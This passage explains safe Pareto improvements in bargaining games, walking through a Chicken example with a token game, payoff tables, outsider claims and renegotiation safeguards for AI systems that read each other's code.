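A simple agreement that both drivers will swerve doesn't meet this condition. It gives each of them 3, but a driver who thinks the other has a 70% chance of swerving expects 3.5 from daring. If both drivers think this, they reject the agreement, dare and each get 0.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this with a *token game*. The drivers first bind themselves to actions and payments that depend on what they will both write. Each then privately writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at the same time.

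In an example adapted from theirs, the second driver has an extra option, Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and leaves her with 0. She would never choose it on her own, because swerving always gives her more. But conceding produces 8 points in total, while every other outcome produces at most 6, and the first driver can give her a share.

| First and second driver write | Without the agreement | With the agreement | What they actually do |
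|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | Both swerve five times in six, and otherwise crash |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | She concedes and he pays her 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | She concedes and he pays her 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | She concedes and he pays her 4 |

Neither driver loses in any row. The agreement halves every original payoff and adds 2.5, so it doesn't change the drivers' incentives. Writing "Dare" is better when

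$$5q + 2.5(1-q) > 4q + 3(1-q),$$

which again means that $q$ is above one third. The drivers should therefore write down whatever they would have done on the road. If each is 70% sure that the other will swerve, both write "Dare" and average 2.5 instead of 0. They didn't have to agree about who would have won.

Making conflict milder without changing anything else creates an incentive problem, even though the remaining chance of a crash looks wasteful. If the agreement replaced the crash with 2 points each and left the other payoffs alone, writing "Dare" would be better whatever the other driver wrote, since 5 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. Both drivers would therefore write "Dare". A driver who had expected the other to swerve would get 2 instead of 5, so she would refuse to take part.

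DiGiovanni raises this problem for one of Yudkowsky's proposals. When two agents disagree about what is fair, each makes a series of offers that get worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until they meet. Neither gains by starting with a greedier demand, and they avoid the worst outcome. But suppose an AI called Clippy is confident that another AI, Friendly, would back down from a real conflict. If Clippy accepts the procedure, Friendly has less to fear and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have done otherwise, but Clippy would then have to verify how Friendly would have behaved in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking an ordinary promise.

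The token game avoids this problem if the drivers treat two games with the same incentives in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper on token games, explicitly assumes a version of this. The assumption seems reasonable for agents that only maximise their expected payoff. But a person who would swerve out of terror on the road might write "Dare" on a piece of paper, and the other driver could then be worse off than without the agreement.

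The example also needs Concede, because in ordinary Chicken every outcome except a crash already produces 6 points, so the drivers have no surplus to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a claim to an outsider. If both drivers write "Dare", they swerve instead and give the resulting 6 points to the claim's owner. Otherwise they do what they wrote. If each writes "Dare" two thirds of the time, the claim pays out in four cases out of nine and is worth about 2.67. Each driver gets half the price in advance, which raises their average payoff from 1.67 to 3. The drivers must not bind themselves to daring before the sale, because that would raise the price.

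There may also be several safe improvements on the same game. In the example with Concede, one agreement adds 2 to each of the first driver's payoffs and leaves the second driver's unchanged, while another does the reverse. Each driver would prefer the agreement that benefits them and could refuse to sign any other. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one. If they fail to agree, they play the original game.

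Finally, both sides must bind themselves to the improvement before their demands collide. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé add a safeguard to programs that read each other's code. If their ordinary moves would lead to a wasteful result, the programs "renegotiate" and replace it with one that is better for both.

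This works only if both programs contain the safeguard and can recognise it in each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that revealing one's strategy or source code may be impractical. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* relies instead on promises that the other side can check afterwards, such as a promise to disarm. DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable AI systems, and focus on putting such safeguards in place before those systems have made any demands.
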